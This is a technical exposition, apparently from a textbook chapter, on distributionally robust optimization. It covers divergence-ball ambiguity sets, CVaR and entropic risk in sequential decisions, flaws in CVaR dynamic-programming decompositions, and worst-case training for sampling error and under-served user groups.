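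Suppose the owner now adds the explosion next door to her model, with a cost of 1,000 and a nominal probability of one in a million. CVaR rises by about 0.02, and the chi-square value rises from 46.6 to about 46.9. The entropic value-at-risk rises from 77 to about 260. A planner who uses a KL ball therefore needs to know whether the probability is one in a million or one in a billion, which she can rarely determine from records. If she gives the explosion probability 0, it has no effect on any of the three values.

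The choice of α determines the radii in this comparison, but an owner could start from a particular error instead. The smallest set that contains the engineer's Q is much tighter for some divergences than for others. The expected cost under Q is 11.8.

| Smallest set that contains Q | Limit | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.936 | 11.8 |
| KL | 0.194 | 12.9 |
| Capped ratio | 10 | 19 |
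| Total variation | 0.18 | 19.9 |

The chi-square ball fits Q well because the engineer's ratios happen to rise almost in proportion to the cost, as they do in that ball's worst case. If Q had moved probability only from the undamaged years to the collapse, the total variation ball would have fitted Q exactly.

### Total variation

In a total variation ball of radius r, the adversary can move a total probability of r. He takes it from the cheapest outcomes and puts it on the most expensive one. What he leaves in place is the worst 1 − r of the original distribution, whose average is CVaR at tail fraction 1 − r. The worst-case mean is therefore

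r × (largest cost) + (1 − r) × CVaR at 1 − r

For the warehouse with r = 0.05, the CVaR at 0.95 is 1.9/0.95 = 2, so the worst case is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.9. Moving probability 0.05 from the undamaged years to the collapse gives the same result, 0.09 × 10 + 0.06 × 100 = 6.9.

Huber's contamination set with ε = 0.05 gave 6.8. Each of its members is within total variation 0.05 of P, but the adversary has to take 5% of the probability of every nominal outcome, including roof damage. In a total variation ball, he takes it all from the undamaged years.

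The limit on an event's probability is now additive. The probability of a collapse can rise from 0.01 to 0.06, and that of an explosion from a nominal one in a million to just over 0.05. An undamaged year keeps a probability of at least 0.85. This suits an owner who thinks that a few per cent of her records may be arbitrarily wrong. It does not suit one who doubts the general level of risk, because rust in every frame might change the probability of an undamaged year by far more than 0.05.

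### Small radii and the variance

For small chi-square balls, the worst case has a simple form. Let m be the mean of X under P. Since L − 1 averages 0,

E_Q[X] − m = E_P[(L − 1)(X − m)] ≤ √( chi-square × variance of X )

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it is an equality when L − 1 is proportional to X − m. In the ball of radius r, the candidate for the worst case is then

L = 1 + (X − m) × √(r / variance)

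If these ratios are nonnegative, they belong to a distribution in the ball, and the worst-case mean is exactly

m + √( r × variance )

The cheapest outcome has the smallest ratio, so the formula is exact as long as r is at most the variance divided by (m − smallest cost)². For the warehouse this limit is 105.39/3.61, or about 29.2, so the formula holds at r = 19 and gives 1.9 + √2002.41, or about 46.6, as in the table. Above the limit, the formula gives too high a value. At r = 99 it gives about 104, although no distribution on the three outcomes has a mean above 100.

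Other smooth divergences behave the same way near P, because φ(s) is close to ½φ″(1)(s − 1)² when s is close to 1. A small ball of radius r therefore resembles a chi-square ball of radius 2r/φ″(1), and the worst-case mean is approximately m + √(2r × variance/φ″(1)). For KL, φ″(1) = 1. The approximation is poor for a skewed cost such as the storm damage. It gives 3.35 at a KL radius of 0.01, where the exact value is 3.63, and 27 at a radius of log 20, where the exact value is 77.

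The amount added to the expected damage grows with the square root of r, so even slight doubt raises it noticeably. A chi-square radius of 0.0001 adds 0.10, and a radius a hundred times larger adds only ten times as much.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define a set's worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which the worst-case expected cost rises as the set begins to grow, and use it to choose between kinds of set. For a smooth φ-divergence, the sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. For total variation, it is proportional to the largest cost minus the smallest. For a cap of 1 + ε on the likelihood ratio, it is the mean cost minus the smallest, which measures spread only below the mean.

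The last result is surprising, because a cap of 1 + ε is CVaR at a tail fraction near 1. Compare the storm damage with its mirror image, a cost of 3.8 in most years, with a 0.09 chance of a gain of 6.2 and a 0.01 chance of a gain of 96.2. Both have mean 1.9 and variance 105.39, so they have the same worst case in a small chi-square ball. With a cap of 1.01, the worst case is 1.92 for the storm damage and 2.88 for the mirror image, because the adversary first takes probability away from the gain of 96.2. A planner who uses 1 − ε times the mean plus ε times CVaR at 0.05 gets the opposite ranking, because the sensitivity is then CVaR minus the mean, which is 26.1 for the storm damage and 1.9 for the mirror image.

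Gotoh and colleagues conclude that a planner should choose the kind of set based on which measure of spread she wants to control. They warn that a decision that lowers one sensitivity can raise another, making it less robust by that second measure than the decision that ignores model error. They also suggest plotting the mean against the sensitivity as the radius varies, to show how much average performance the planner gives up for each reduction in sensitivity. In an inventory problem where this loss was large, they found that contracts for returning unsold stock improved the trade-off.

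### A ball around a tail average

An owner who both dislikes spread and doubts P can take the highest CVaR over a divergence ball. For CVaR at α, Gotoh and colleagues find that the sensitivity to a smooth φ-divergence is 1/α times the one for the mean, applied to the part of the cost above value-at-risk. For the warehouse at α = 0.05, that part is 90 in a collapse and 0 otherwise, with standard deviation 8.95. A chi-square radius of 0.01 then raises CVaR from 28 to

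28 + 20 × 8.95 × √0.01 = 45.9

The same radius raises the mean from 1.9 to 2.9 in the worst case. It lets the probability of a collapse rise from 0.01 to almost 0.02, and the collapse already carries a fifth of the tail average's weight. An owner who moves from the mean to a tail average because she mistrusts her model therefore depends more on the part of the model she can check least. Her CVaR under P still exceeds the worst-case mean over this small ball, but it does not describe the tail if P is slightly wrong.

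Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025), in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, treat the larger class of rank-dependent measures, which combine a distortion function, as in the spectral measures above, with a utility function for money. They minimize the worst value of such a measure over a φ-divergence ball. This is difficult because the weight on each outcome depends on its rank, which changes with the decision.

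When the distortion ψ is concave, the problem can be written without ranking outcomes. The rank-dependent measure under a given Q is then the worst-case mean over the distributions that give each event A a probability of at most ψ(Q(A)). The adversary chooses a Q in the ball and a second distribution limited by Q, so the planner faces an ordinary worst-case expectation over a larger convex set. With CVaR's distortion and a cap on the ratios, the two limits combine into a single cap, as in the earlier example where a cap of 2 and a tail fraction of 0.05 gave CVaR at 0.025.

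Removing the ranking leaves one constraint for every event. Three outcomes have 8 events, but fifty yearly records have more than 10¹⁵. Jin and colleagues therefore develop two algorithms that compute upper and lower bounds on the optimal value, prove that the bounds converge to it, and test the algorithms on inventory and portfolio problems. Their method also covers distortions that are concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones, which describe people who give extra weight to both the best and the worst rare outcomes. Such a measure is not coherent even when utility is linear in money, so it cannot be written as a worst-case expectation over a set of distributions, and only the ball represents doubt about the model.

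## Sequential decisions: the CVaR of a trajectory and an adversary with a budget

In the examples so far, the owner has made one decision and seen one outcome. In a plan that runs for years, she decides again after each outcome, and the model's probabilities can be wrong at one step or at all of them. CVaR's cap of 1/α still applies to each complete sequence of outcomes, so the error it allows at one step depends on the errors at the others.

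The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a cost for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(x′ | x, a), which give the chance of reaching state x′ after taking action a in state x, regardless of earlier events. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may use the whole history. The sequence of states visited is called a path, or trajectory. For a given policy, the nominal probability of a path is the product of the transition probabilities along it.

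A planner can minimize the expected total cost by dynamic programming, which works backwards. The lowest expected cost from a state is the minimum, over actions, of the immediate cost plus the expected lowest cost from the next state. The resulting policy depends only on the current state and the time. Dynamic programming works here because the expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs at each step. CVaR is not generally additive, so a policy that minimizes the CVaR of the total cost (a static risk) may also have to depend on the cost accumulated so far.

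### A budget for the whole path

Fix a policy, and let X be the total cost of a path. The duality for CVaR applies to any random cost, so the CVaR of X at α is the largest expected total cost over all distributions that make no path more than 1/α times as likely as the model does. Chow and colleagues express this cap in terms of single steps. An adversary multiplies the transition probability at step t by a factor δₜ, subject to the condition that the probabilities out of each state still sum to 1. The likelihood ratio of a path is the product of the factors along it, so the cap becomes

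δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α on every path

The right side is the adversary's budget. At α = 0.05 it is 20, so he can make one event on a path 20 times as likely, two events about 4.5 times as likely each, or ten events about 1.35 times as likely each. Making a step half as likely doubles his budget for the rest of that path, so he can then make later events up to a combined 40 times as likely.

Any distribution Q over paths can be split into factors, one for each step. The factor at a step is the probability under Q of the next state given the history so far, divided by the nominal transition probability. The product of these factors along a path is the path's likelihood ratio. Every distribution within the cap therefore corresponds to some choice of factors within the budget, as long as the factors may depend on the history.

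Two coins show that this last condition matters. A process tosses a fair coin, passes through a waiting state that is the same whatever the result, and then tosses another fair coin. Each head costs 1. The total cost is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so at α = 3/4

CVaR = (1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1) / (3/4) = 4/3

In the worst case, the sequence tails-tails has probability 0 and the other three sequences have probability 1/3 each. The first coin therefore shows heads with probability 2/3. The second coin is fair after heads and certain to show heads after tails. The adversary has to remember the first result, which the waiting state does not record.

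Suppose the adversary must choose a single probability of heads for each coin, p for the first and q for the second. Two heads then have a likelihood ratio of 4pq, and heads followed by tails has 4p(1 − q). Neither ratio may exceed 4/3, and they add up to 4p, so p is at most 2/3. By the same argument, q is at most 2/3. The limit on two heads also requires pq ≤ 1/3. Under these limits, the expected cost p + q is at most 7/6, reached when one probability is 2/3 and the other is 1/2. This is less than the CVaR of 4/3.

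Proposition 1 of Chow and colleagues describes the perturbed process as a Markov chain, with factors that depend only on the time and the two states in each transition. Read literally, the proposition is false for the coins, where one side of its equation is 4/3 and the other is 7/6. The proof replaces the product of factors with an arbitrary weight on each path, which is valid only if the factors can depend on the history. Grand-Clément, who follows their formulation, makes the equation exact by writing the perturbed transition probabilities as functions of all past states. If the true environment is an MDP whose transition probabilities differ from the model's by no more than the budget allows, CVaR still bounds its expected cost. But the bound also covers errors that depend on earlier history, which such an environment cannot produce.

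Grand-Clément gives a similar result for the entropic value-at-risk, the worst-case mean over a KL ball. The KL divergence of a distribution over paths is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, and the adversary must keep this sum at or below log(1/α). Because the limit applies to an average over paths, he can change the probabilities a lot along a rare path if he changes them little along the common ones.

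### An experiment with moved obstacles

Chow and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated vehicle that crosses a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move costs 1 and goes to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.05. Hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the run. They computed two policies on the original map, one minimizing expected cost and the other minimizing CVaR at α = 0.11. They then made 20 altered maps by shifting each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability one half, and ran each policy 20 times on each altered map.

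The policy that minimized expected cost failed in more than 120 of the 400 runs, and the CVaR policy failed in 5. Because the CVaR policy took a longer route, its average cost on successful runs was about 4% higher (18.9 versus 18.1).

The theorem does not explain this result. On the original map, a vehicle that enters a free cell continues its journey. If an obstacle has moved into that cell, the run ends there. That outcome has probability 0 in the model, so the ambiguity set excludes it. The CVaR policy probably did well because its route, which kept away from the mapped obstacles to guard against random moves, also avoided most of the cells to which those obstacles could move. If the altered maps had instead contained obstacles in open areas far from the mapped ones, a planner using CVaR would have had no reason to avoid them.

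### A fresh cap at every step

Instead of applying a risk measure once to the total cost, a planner can apply it at every step. She computes the risk of the last cost from each state, treats it as a sure cost in that state, adds it to the cost before, computes the risk of the sum, and continues back to the start:

ρ( X₁ + ρ( X₂ + ρ( X₃ + … ) ) )

Nested risk applies a risk measure ρ at every step, conditional on the history up to that step. If ρ is CVaR at α, the adversary may multiply any transition probability by up to 1/α at every step, whatever he did before. The set of transition probabilities available to him, his ambiguity set, is called rectangular because he chooses them independently for each state and action. As Chow and colleagues report, Takayuki Osogami showed in 2012 that minimizing nested coherent risk is equivalent to minimizing the worst-case expected cost over a rectangular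 set of transition probabilities, a problem known as a robust MDP. Dynamic programming then works as usual, and according to Grand-Clément the planner needs to know only the current state and the time.

The caps multiply across steps, so over T steps a path can become up to (1/α)^T times as likely. For α = 0.05, that is 400 times after two steps and about 10¹³ times after ten. Suppose the warehouse owner repairs all damage at the end of each year, and the years are independent. Nested CVaR then adds up the yearly CVaRs of 28. Static CVaR averages over the worst 5% of whole periods, which contain some bad years and many good ones. The table compares both with the expected cost if the engineer's Q is right in every year.

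| Years | Expected cost under P | Static CVaR at 0.05 | Nested CVaR at 0.05 | Expected cost under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 28 | 28 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 19 | 123 | 280 | 118 |
| 100 | 190 | about 450 | 2,800 | 1,180 |

Chow and colleagues consider nested risk very conservative because the worst can happen at every step, and they present the path-wise budget as a milder alternative. The table supports them if the owner is concerned about bad luck, since the nested value assumes damage in every year of a century.

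The comparison changes if she doubts the model. Under the engineer's Q, a collapse is ten times as likely as in the model every year. That is below the cap of 20, so a cap that renews each year covers the error over any period. A single budget for the whole path does not, since ten collapses in ten years are 10¹⁰ times as likely under Q as under P. The ten-year static value still slightly exceeds the expected cost under Q, but only because static CVaR overestimates other costs. The hundred-year static value is less than half the expected cost under Q. Even an error that makes each step of a path only 1.1 times as likely exhausts a budget of 20 after 31 steps. To protect against a persistent error, a planner with a static measure would have to reduce α as the horizon grows.

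In 2012, Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu proposed a budget for errors that are neither persistent nor limited by a product of ratios. The adversary may depart from the nominal transition probabilities on at most k steps of a path. Grand-Clément shows that the planner can solve this problem by dynamic programming if she adds the number of departures so far to the state, but she must then be able to tell whether a departure has occurred. The value of k can come from knowledge of the system, such as how many components could plausibly fail during one mission, which is easier to estimate than the largest ratio between two path probabilities.

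### Why nested risk depends on timing

Nested CVaR is not always higher than static CVaR. Suppose a loss of 100 occurs if a building has at least one of two independent faults, each with probability 0.1, so that the loss has probability 0.19. If an inspector reports on both faults at once, the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.19 × 100 / 0.2 = 95. Now suppose he reports on the second fault a week after the first. If the first fault is absent, the CVaR of the remaining loss is 0.1 × 100 / 0.2 = 50, and one step earlier the nested value is

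(0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 50) / 0.2 = 75

In the static worst case, the second fault becomes nine times as likely when the first does not occur, but the cap at each step allows at most a factor of 5.

If the loss occurs only when both faults are present, the order reverses. The loss has probability 0.01, so a single report gives a CVaR of 5. With two reports, the CVaR after a first fault is 50, and the nested value at the start is 0.1 × 50 / 0.2 = 25.

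In each case, the loss has the same distribution whether there are one or two reports, yet its nested risk changes. Nested CVaR is therefore not law-invariant, although CVaR is. Holding meetings twice as often, or splitting a simulation into shorter time steps, can change a plan's nested risk even when its costs stay the same. A planner who chooses α by thinking about the worst 5% of outcomes no longer knows which outcomes she is averaging.

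The entropic measure avoids the problem. Write it as λ log E_P[e^(X/λ)], and let X₁ and X₂ be the costs of two successive steps. Since the exponential of a sum is a product,

λ log E_P[e^((X₁ + X₂)/λ)] = λ log E_P[e^((X₁ + R)/λ)], where R = λ log E_P[e^(X₂/λ) | first step]

R is the entropic risk of the second cost conditional on the first step, so the nested and static values agree. In the dual, the adversary incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of KL divergence, and the divergence of a path distribution is a sum over steps. The penalty rate is the same everywhere on the path, and the adversary has no budget to track.

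Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general conditions, the entropic measures are the only ones that are both law-invariant and time-consistent, meaning that a planner can evaluate them step by step in this way. The family includes its two limits, the mean (λ → ∞) and the largest possible cost (λ → 0), which are its only coherent members. With a coherent measure between the mean and the maximum, a planner must either give up step-by-step evaluation with the same measure or accept that the risk depends on when information arrives.

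### A recursion that tracks the remaining budget

The adversary can keep track of his remaining budget instead of the full history. If he makes a step ξ times as likely, his remaining budget is 1/(αξ), so he faces the rest of the path as if the tail fraction were αξ. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler proved that, for a fixed policy, the CVaR at each step is a weighted average of later CVaRs at these adjusted tail fractions. In the coin example at α = 3/4, the adversary makes heads 4/3 times as likely on the first toss. The tail fraction after heads is then 1, so the CVaR of the second toss is its mean, 1/2. After tails, the tail fraction is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the CVaR of the second toss is 1. The total is 2/3 × (1 + 1/2) + 1/3 × 1 = 4/3.

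Chow and colleagues turned this decomposition into a method for finding a policy. They add the current tail fraction y to the state and compute, with discounting left out,

V(x, y) = min over a of ( C(x, a) + max over ξ of Σ P(x′ | x, a) ξ(x′) V(x′, yξ(x′)) )

where C is the immediate cost, the sum runs over the next states x′, and the factors ξ lie between 0 and 1/y and average 1. The method seemed attractive because y always stays between 0 and 1 and because one computation would serve every initial α. The authors computed V at a few values of y and interpolated between them, and they gave bounds on the resulting error. On the grid above, with 3,312 states and 21 values of y, this took about two hours.

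Other researchers adopted the method for tasks such as planning the motion of automated vehicles, but it can return the wrong answer. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, gave a counterexample that needs only one decision. The process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 the planner gains 10. In state 1 she can decline a gamble, at no cost, or accept it, in which case she gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. Let α = 0.5. If she accepts, the worst half of the outcomes consists of the loss of 50, with probability 0.2, and gains of 10, with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is

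(0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = 14

If she declines, the worst half is state 1, and the CVaR is 0. Declining is best, but the recursion returns −4, a gain that no policy achieves.

The order of moves explains the discrepancy. Let w be the probability that the adversary assigns to state 1. The tail fraction there is then also w, and the gamble has a negative CVaR only if w is above 0.6. In the recursion, the planner therefore accepts the gamble when w is above 0.6 and declines it below. Against that response the adversary can do no better than w = 0.6, which makes the value 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−10) = −4. But w belongs to a hypothetical worst case, and a planner in state 1 cannot observe it. She has to choose one action, and the adversary can then pick the worst w for that action. If she declines, he picks w = 1, which gives a cost of 0. The recursion exchanges the planner's minimum and the adversary's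 maximum, which changes the value here, and a finer grid of tail fractions doesn't fix that.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, studied the error for the policy that the recursion returns. For costs, their result means that the recursion's value is never above that policy's true CVaR and can be below it, so any error understates the risk. In the example of Hau and colleagues, the envelope contains the distribution that makes state 1 certain. Under that distribution, declining has an expected cost of 0, which is higher than the supposed worst case of −4.

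Godbout and Durand trace the gap to inconsistent tail fractions. In their main example, also taken from Hau and colleagues, the process reaches a state s₁ with probability one half, and the possible actions there are a₁, a₂ and a₃. At an initial tail fraction of 0.5, the worst case computed by the recursion leaves the chance of reaching s₁ unchanged. The tail fraction in s₁ is then 0.5, at which the recursion selects a₂. But the worst half of the outcomes under that policy all pass through s₁, so the true worst case doubles the chance of reaching it. That makes the tail fraction there 1, at which the recursion selects a₁. No assignment of tail fractions is consistent with both the worst case and the actions. The best action at an initial tail fraction of 0.5 is a₃.

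The same example shows that we cannot compute one policy for every initial α. The adversary's factor on s₁ depends on the planner's action there, and its product with α is the same for three values of α.

| Initial α | Best action in s₁ | Adversary's factor on s₁ | Tail fraction in s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | a₂ | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | a₃ | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | a₁ | 2/3 | 0.5 |

A deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the tail fraction would have to take three different actions for the same inputs. This rules out every algorithm that searches for a single policy of this kind, and Godbout and Durand recommend finding a separate policy for each risk level.

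Hau and colleagues confirm that the decomposition still gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the hypothetical tail fraction. For the entropic value-at-risk, they found that a recursion proposed by other researchers is wrong even for a fixed policy, because it carries the remaining budget along each path as if the limit applied to each path separately. Their corrected version works for evaluation but still fails when the planner uses it to choose actions. Value-at-risk has a recursion that finds the best policy, because allocating tail fractions and choosing actions are both minimizations (for costs) and can be exchanged without changing the result. However, value-at-risk is not coherent, so it does not offer CVaR's protection.

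A planner can still minimize static CVaR exactly through the reserve formula. For a fixed reserve, the formula is an ordinary expected cost, and dynamic programming finds the best policy if the state includes the cost so far. The planner then searches for the best reserve. Both steps are minimizations, so their order doesn't matter. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that a policy using only this enlarged state is optimal. However, the accumulated cost can take any value in an unbounded range, which is why researchers turned to the tail fraction. Each α also needs its own calculation.

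### Caution after good luck

Even a policy with the lowest possible CVaR may behave oddly on some paths. Suppose the first step costs 0 or 100 with equal probability. After a cost of 0, the planner can pay 10 for insurance or accept a 0.1 chance of losing 60. At α = 0.5, the worst half consists of the paths that began with a cost of 100, so the CVaR is 100 whether or not she buys the insurance. The adversary gives the paths that began with a cost of 0 probability 0, and the tail fraction on them falls to 0. At that level, the recursion of Chow and colleagues minimizes the largest possible cost, so the policy buys the insurance. The policy is therefore most cautious on the paths that began best, even though this caution doesn't lower the CVaR.

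Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, show that several policies can attain the optimal CVaR, and they propose choosing the one with the lowest expected cost. In the example, that policy declines the insurance because the premium of 10 exceeds the expected loss of 6. In four test domains, their algorithm had a lower expected cost than the best existing method while keeping the CVaR optimal.

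Their approach suits a planner who trusts the model. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the thesis that includes this work, states that the work assumes an exactly known MDP. If the true chance of losing 60 is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the uninsured planner loses 12 on average after a lucky start, and insurance would have been better. This error is within the budget of 2, so the bound of 100 on the expected total cost still holds. But the bound depends only on the unlucky paths, so it does not ensure that she acts well on every path. A planner who wants to be robust after every history needs a new ambiguity set at each step, which leads back to nested risk.

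### One budget for each policy

The budget theorem is stated for a fixed policy, and the distribution over paths to which the cap applies depends on that policy. Grand-Clément points out that the ambiguity sets therefore vary with the policy and the initial distribution. In the usual robust MDP, by contrast, one unknown set of transition probabilities governs every policy the planner might choose.

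Consider a robot that has to take goods worth 100 over an icy bridge. On each crossing it slips with a nominal probability of 0.01 and loses its load. It can carry everything at once or make ten trips with goods worth 10 each. The expected loss is 1 either way, but the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20 for the single trip and about 10.9 for the ten trips. The second figure is lower partly because slips on different trips are independent. But if the ice is so bad that the true probability of slipping is 0.2, the robot loses goods worth 20 on average with either plan. For the single trip, this is the largest error that the adversary's set allows. For ten trips, the adversary must spread the same budget over ten crossings, so the set excludes it. The condition of the ice does not depend on the number of trips, yet the CVaR planner allows for a much larger error in the slip probability for one trip than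 for ten. With nested CVaR, both plans have a risk of 20.

The adversary can also change the odds of the planner's own random choices. Suppose a trap that costs 100 is behind the left or the right door, with probability one half each in the model. If the planner doubts this probability, she can toss a fair coin to choose a door. Her expected cost is then 50 wherever the trap is, while it could be 100 if she always chose the left door. However, CVaR at α = 0.5 is 100 for both policies, because a path includes the result of her coin toss, and the adversary can double the probability of the paths on which the coin leads her to the trap. As in the urn problem, a planner who doubts only the environment benefits from tossing the coin, but a cap on the probabilities of whole paths lets the adversary change the coin's odds as well as the trap's.

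The same thesis handles uncertainty about the environment by placing a prior distribution over possible MDPs and minimizing the CVaR of the total cost over both the unknown MDP and the random events within it. The adversary then has to use its budget only once to impose a persistent error. If the warehouse owner gives a prior probability of 0.1 to the engineer's Q being right in every year, the adversary can make Q certain by multiplying that probability by 10, and her CVaR at α = 0.05 over a hundred years is at least 1,180. This protection requires her to have given Q a prior probability of at least 0.05.

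Without such a prior, static CVaR gives a separate guarantee for each policy. A policy's true expected cost is at most its CVaR if no path under that policy is more than 1/α times as likely in the true environment as in the model. One wrong transition probability can satisfy this condition for a policy that visits the affected state once and violate it for a policy that returns there every day. The second policy may still have the lower CVaR, in which case the planner chooses it even though its guarantee does not apply.

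## Learning from a sample: sampling error, changed populations and worst-case training

So far the owner has been given a nominal distribution. In machine learning, the nominal distribution is usually the training sample, with probability 1/n on each of its n examples. The cost is the loss, which is large when a model's prediction fits an example badly. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the sample. Worst-case training minimizes the highest average loss under any distribution in an ambiguity set around the sample, such as a divergence ball.

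A sample may differ by chance from the population it came from, which is sampling error. Even a representative sample can mislead if people use the model on a different population. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but the difference between populations does not, so the two problems need balls of different sizes.

### A ball that shrinks as the sample grows

Suppose the owner took her probabilities from n independent records, of which 90% showed no damage, 9% a damaged roof and 1% a collapse. She wants an upper bound on the true expected cost that holds with probability 0.95. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, show that she can use the worst-case mean over a ball of radius ρ/n around the sample, for any smooth φ-divergence with φ″(1) = 2, such as chi-square. Here ρ is 1.645², or about 2.71, because a standard normal variable stays below 1.645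 with probability 0.95. The square-root formula for small chi-square balls then gives

sample mean + 1.645 × √(sample variance / n)

This is the usual textbook confidence bound for a mean, now written as a worst case over distributions.

| Records n | Radius 2.71/n | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 3.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.00027 | 2.07 |

If an insurer charges a premium of 2.2, an owner with 1,000 records buys the policy and an owner with 10,000 declines. CVaR at 0.05 is 28 regardless of how many records the owner has.

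The ball protects only against sampling error. The engineer's Q has a chi-square divergence of 0.936, about 35 times the radius for 100 records, so the ball excludes it. If the records describe sound buildings and her frames have rusted since, the bound does not apply to her.

This guarantee covers one given cost, whereas the bound would hold for every cost at once if the true distribution lay in the envelope. With three outcomes and a large sample, the ball contains the true distribution only about 74% of the time. If the cost varies continuously, the ball never contains it, because the true distribution gives probability zero to any finite list of sampled values. The bound still holds 95% of the time, because for a given cost the ball only needs to contain some distribution whose mean is at least as high as the true mean.

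Duchi and colleagues extend the bound from a single cost to the lowest expected cost that any decision can achieve, but this does not bound the true cost of the decision the planner picks. Duchi and Namkoong (2016) give such a bound for bounded losses in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. With probability approaching 1 as ρ grows, the true expected loss of the chosen decision exceeds its worst-case value by at most a constant times ρ/n.

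The 95% coverage is a limit for large n, and convergence is slow when disasters are rare. If the warehouse's true probabilities are those in the model, a sample of 100 records often contains no collapse. A sample with nine damaged roofs and no collapse gives a bound of 1.37, below the true mean of 1.9. The bound fails in about a third of samples of 100, instead of one in twenty. With 1,000 records it still fails about 9% of the time.

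The worst-case mean equals the sample mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so minimizing it penalizes variance. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the worst-case mean is convex in a model's parameters whenever the loss is. Adding the penalty directly to the sample mean can make the problem very hard to solve, because the standard deviation of the loss is generally not convex in those parameters.

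Duchi and Namkoong also construct a case where the penalty beats ordinary training. The data take the values −1, 0 and 1, where 0 has a small probability δ and the other two are equally likely. The task is to estimate the median, which is 0, by minimizing the absolute error. If more than half of a sample is 1s, minimizing the average loss gives the estimate 1. With δ = 1/√n and n of 20 or more, the estimate from average loss has an excess expected loss of at least 1/√n with probability at least 0.088. The excess for the worst-case estimate is at most 45 log n / n, with probability at least 1 − 4/n. The second bound falls much faster, but because of the factor 45 it is smaller only when n exceeds about 330,000. Duchi and Namkoong call the setting contrived, since they measure each loss relative to the loss of the right answer, so the right answer's loss has no variance.

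In other cases the penalty helps little or does harm. For linear regression with a correct model and normal errors, ordinary least squares is already essentially optimal. In smooth problems where the variance of the loss changes with the parameters near the best solution, the worst-case estimate has an extra bias of order √(ρ/n). In the classification experiments, the penalty improved accuracy on rare classes but slightly reduced it on common ones.

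### A ball whose size the sample cannot supply

Suppose a warehouse owner uses a program to look for roof damage in aerial photographs. She tests it on 1,000 photographs, 900 from inland and 100 from the coast. It misjudges 45 of the inland ones (5%) and 20 of the coastal ones (20%), so its error rate is 6.5%. The ball for sampling error gives an upper bound of 7.8%. Then she sells her inland warehouses, and the error rate becomes 20%. Testing on a million photographs in the old proportions would not have revealed this risk, because it would only have moved the bound closer to 6.5%.

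To cover this change with a divergence ball, she needs a radius large enough to include a population of only coastal photographs. The earlier comparison of nested sets shows that a chi-square radius of 1/α − 1 is enough for any subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the population, and here that is 9. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) aims to protect groups that nobody has identified, and uses a radius of (1/α − 1)², which is 81 here. This is larger than necessary for groups smaller than half the population.

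| Ambiguity set | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|
| Chi-square, radius 0.0027 (sampling error) | 7.8% |
| Any mixture of the inland and coastal groups | 20% |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 65% |
| Chi-square, radius 9 | 80% |
| Chi-square, radius 81 | 100% |

The last three sets cover the coast but give figures far above 20%, because the adversary can select misjudged photographs wherever they were taken. Under CVaR, the worst tenth of the sample contains all 65 errors. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their bound is tight when everyone in a group has about the same loss, and loose when a group with a low average loss contains a few people with very high losses.

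The sample does not determine the right radius. The photographs show that the coast makes up a tenth of the current mix, but not whether next year's mix will be half coastal (a divergence of 1.8) or wholly coastal (9). The owner could learn this from her business plans, or from how the mix changed in the past. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) similarly distinguish methods whose radius shrinks as the sample grows from their own setting, in which it stays fixed.

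### Minority users under repeated training

Hashimoto and colleagues study a service that repeatedly retrains its model on its current users. In each round, users stay or leave depending on their loss, and new users arrive. If a small group has a high loss, more of its members leave, so it makes up a smaller share of the next round's training data and its loss rises further.

Suppose a service must pick a single number for two groups whose ideal numbers are −1 and 1, and each user's loss is the distance between their ideal number and the chosen one. If the groups are equal in size, every number between −1 and 1 has the same average loss. If one group is even slightly larger, average-loss training picks that group's number and gives the other group a loss of 2. Worst-case training picks a number close to 0 even if one group has shrunk to a tenth of the users.

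In a simulation, 1,000 new users from each of two groups joined every round, and users left at a rate equal to their group's error rate. One linear rule was accurate for both groups, but the best linear rule for either group was right only half the time on the other. With average-loss training, the minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. With a chi-square worst-case loss, it stayed at about 80%. When the minority was only 1% of users, its accuracy was still 75%, even though the guarantee did not cover it because the radius was set for groups of at least 20%.

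They also tested a text-completion tool. They trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets, varying the share written in African-American English, and asked 1,000 paid online workers to retype tweets with the tool's help. Among workers who retyped tweets in the minority dialect, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share willing to keep using the tool from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction among those who retyped tweets in the majority dialect fell slightly.

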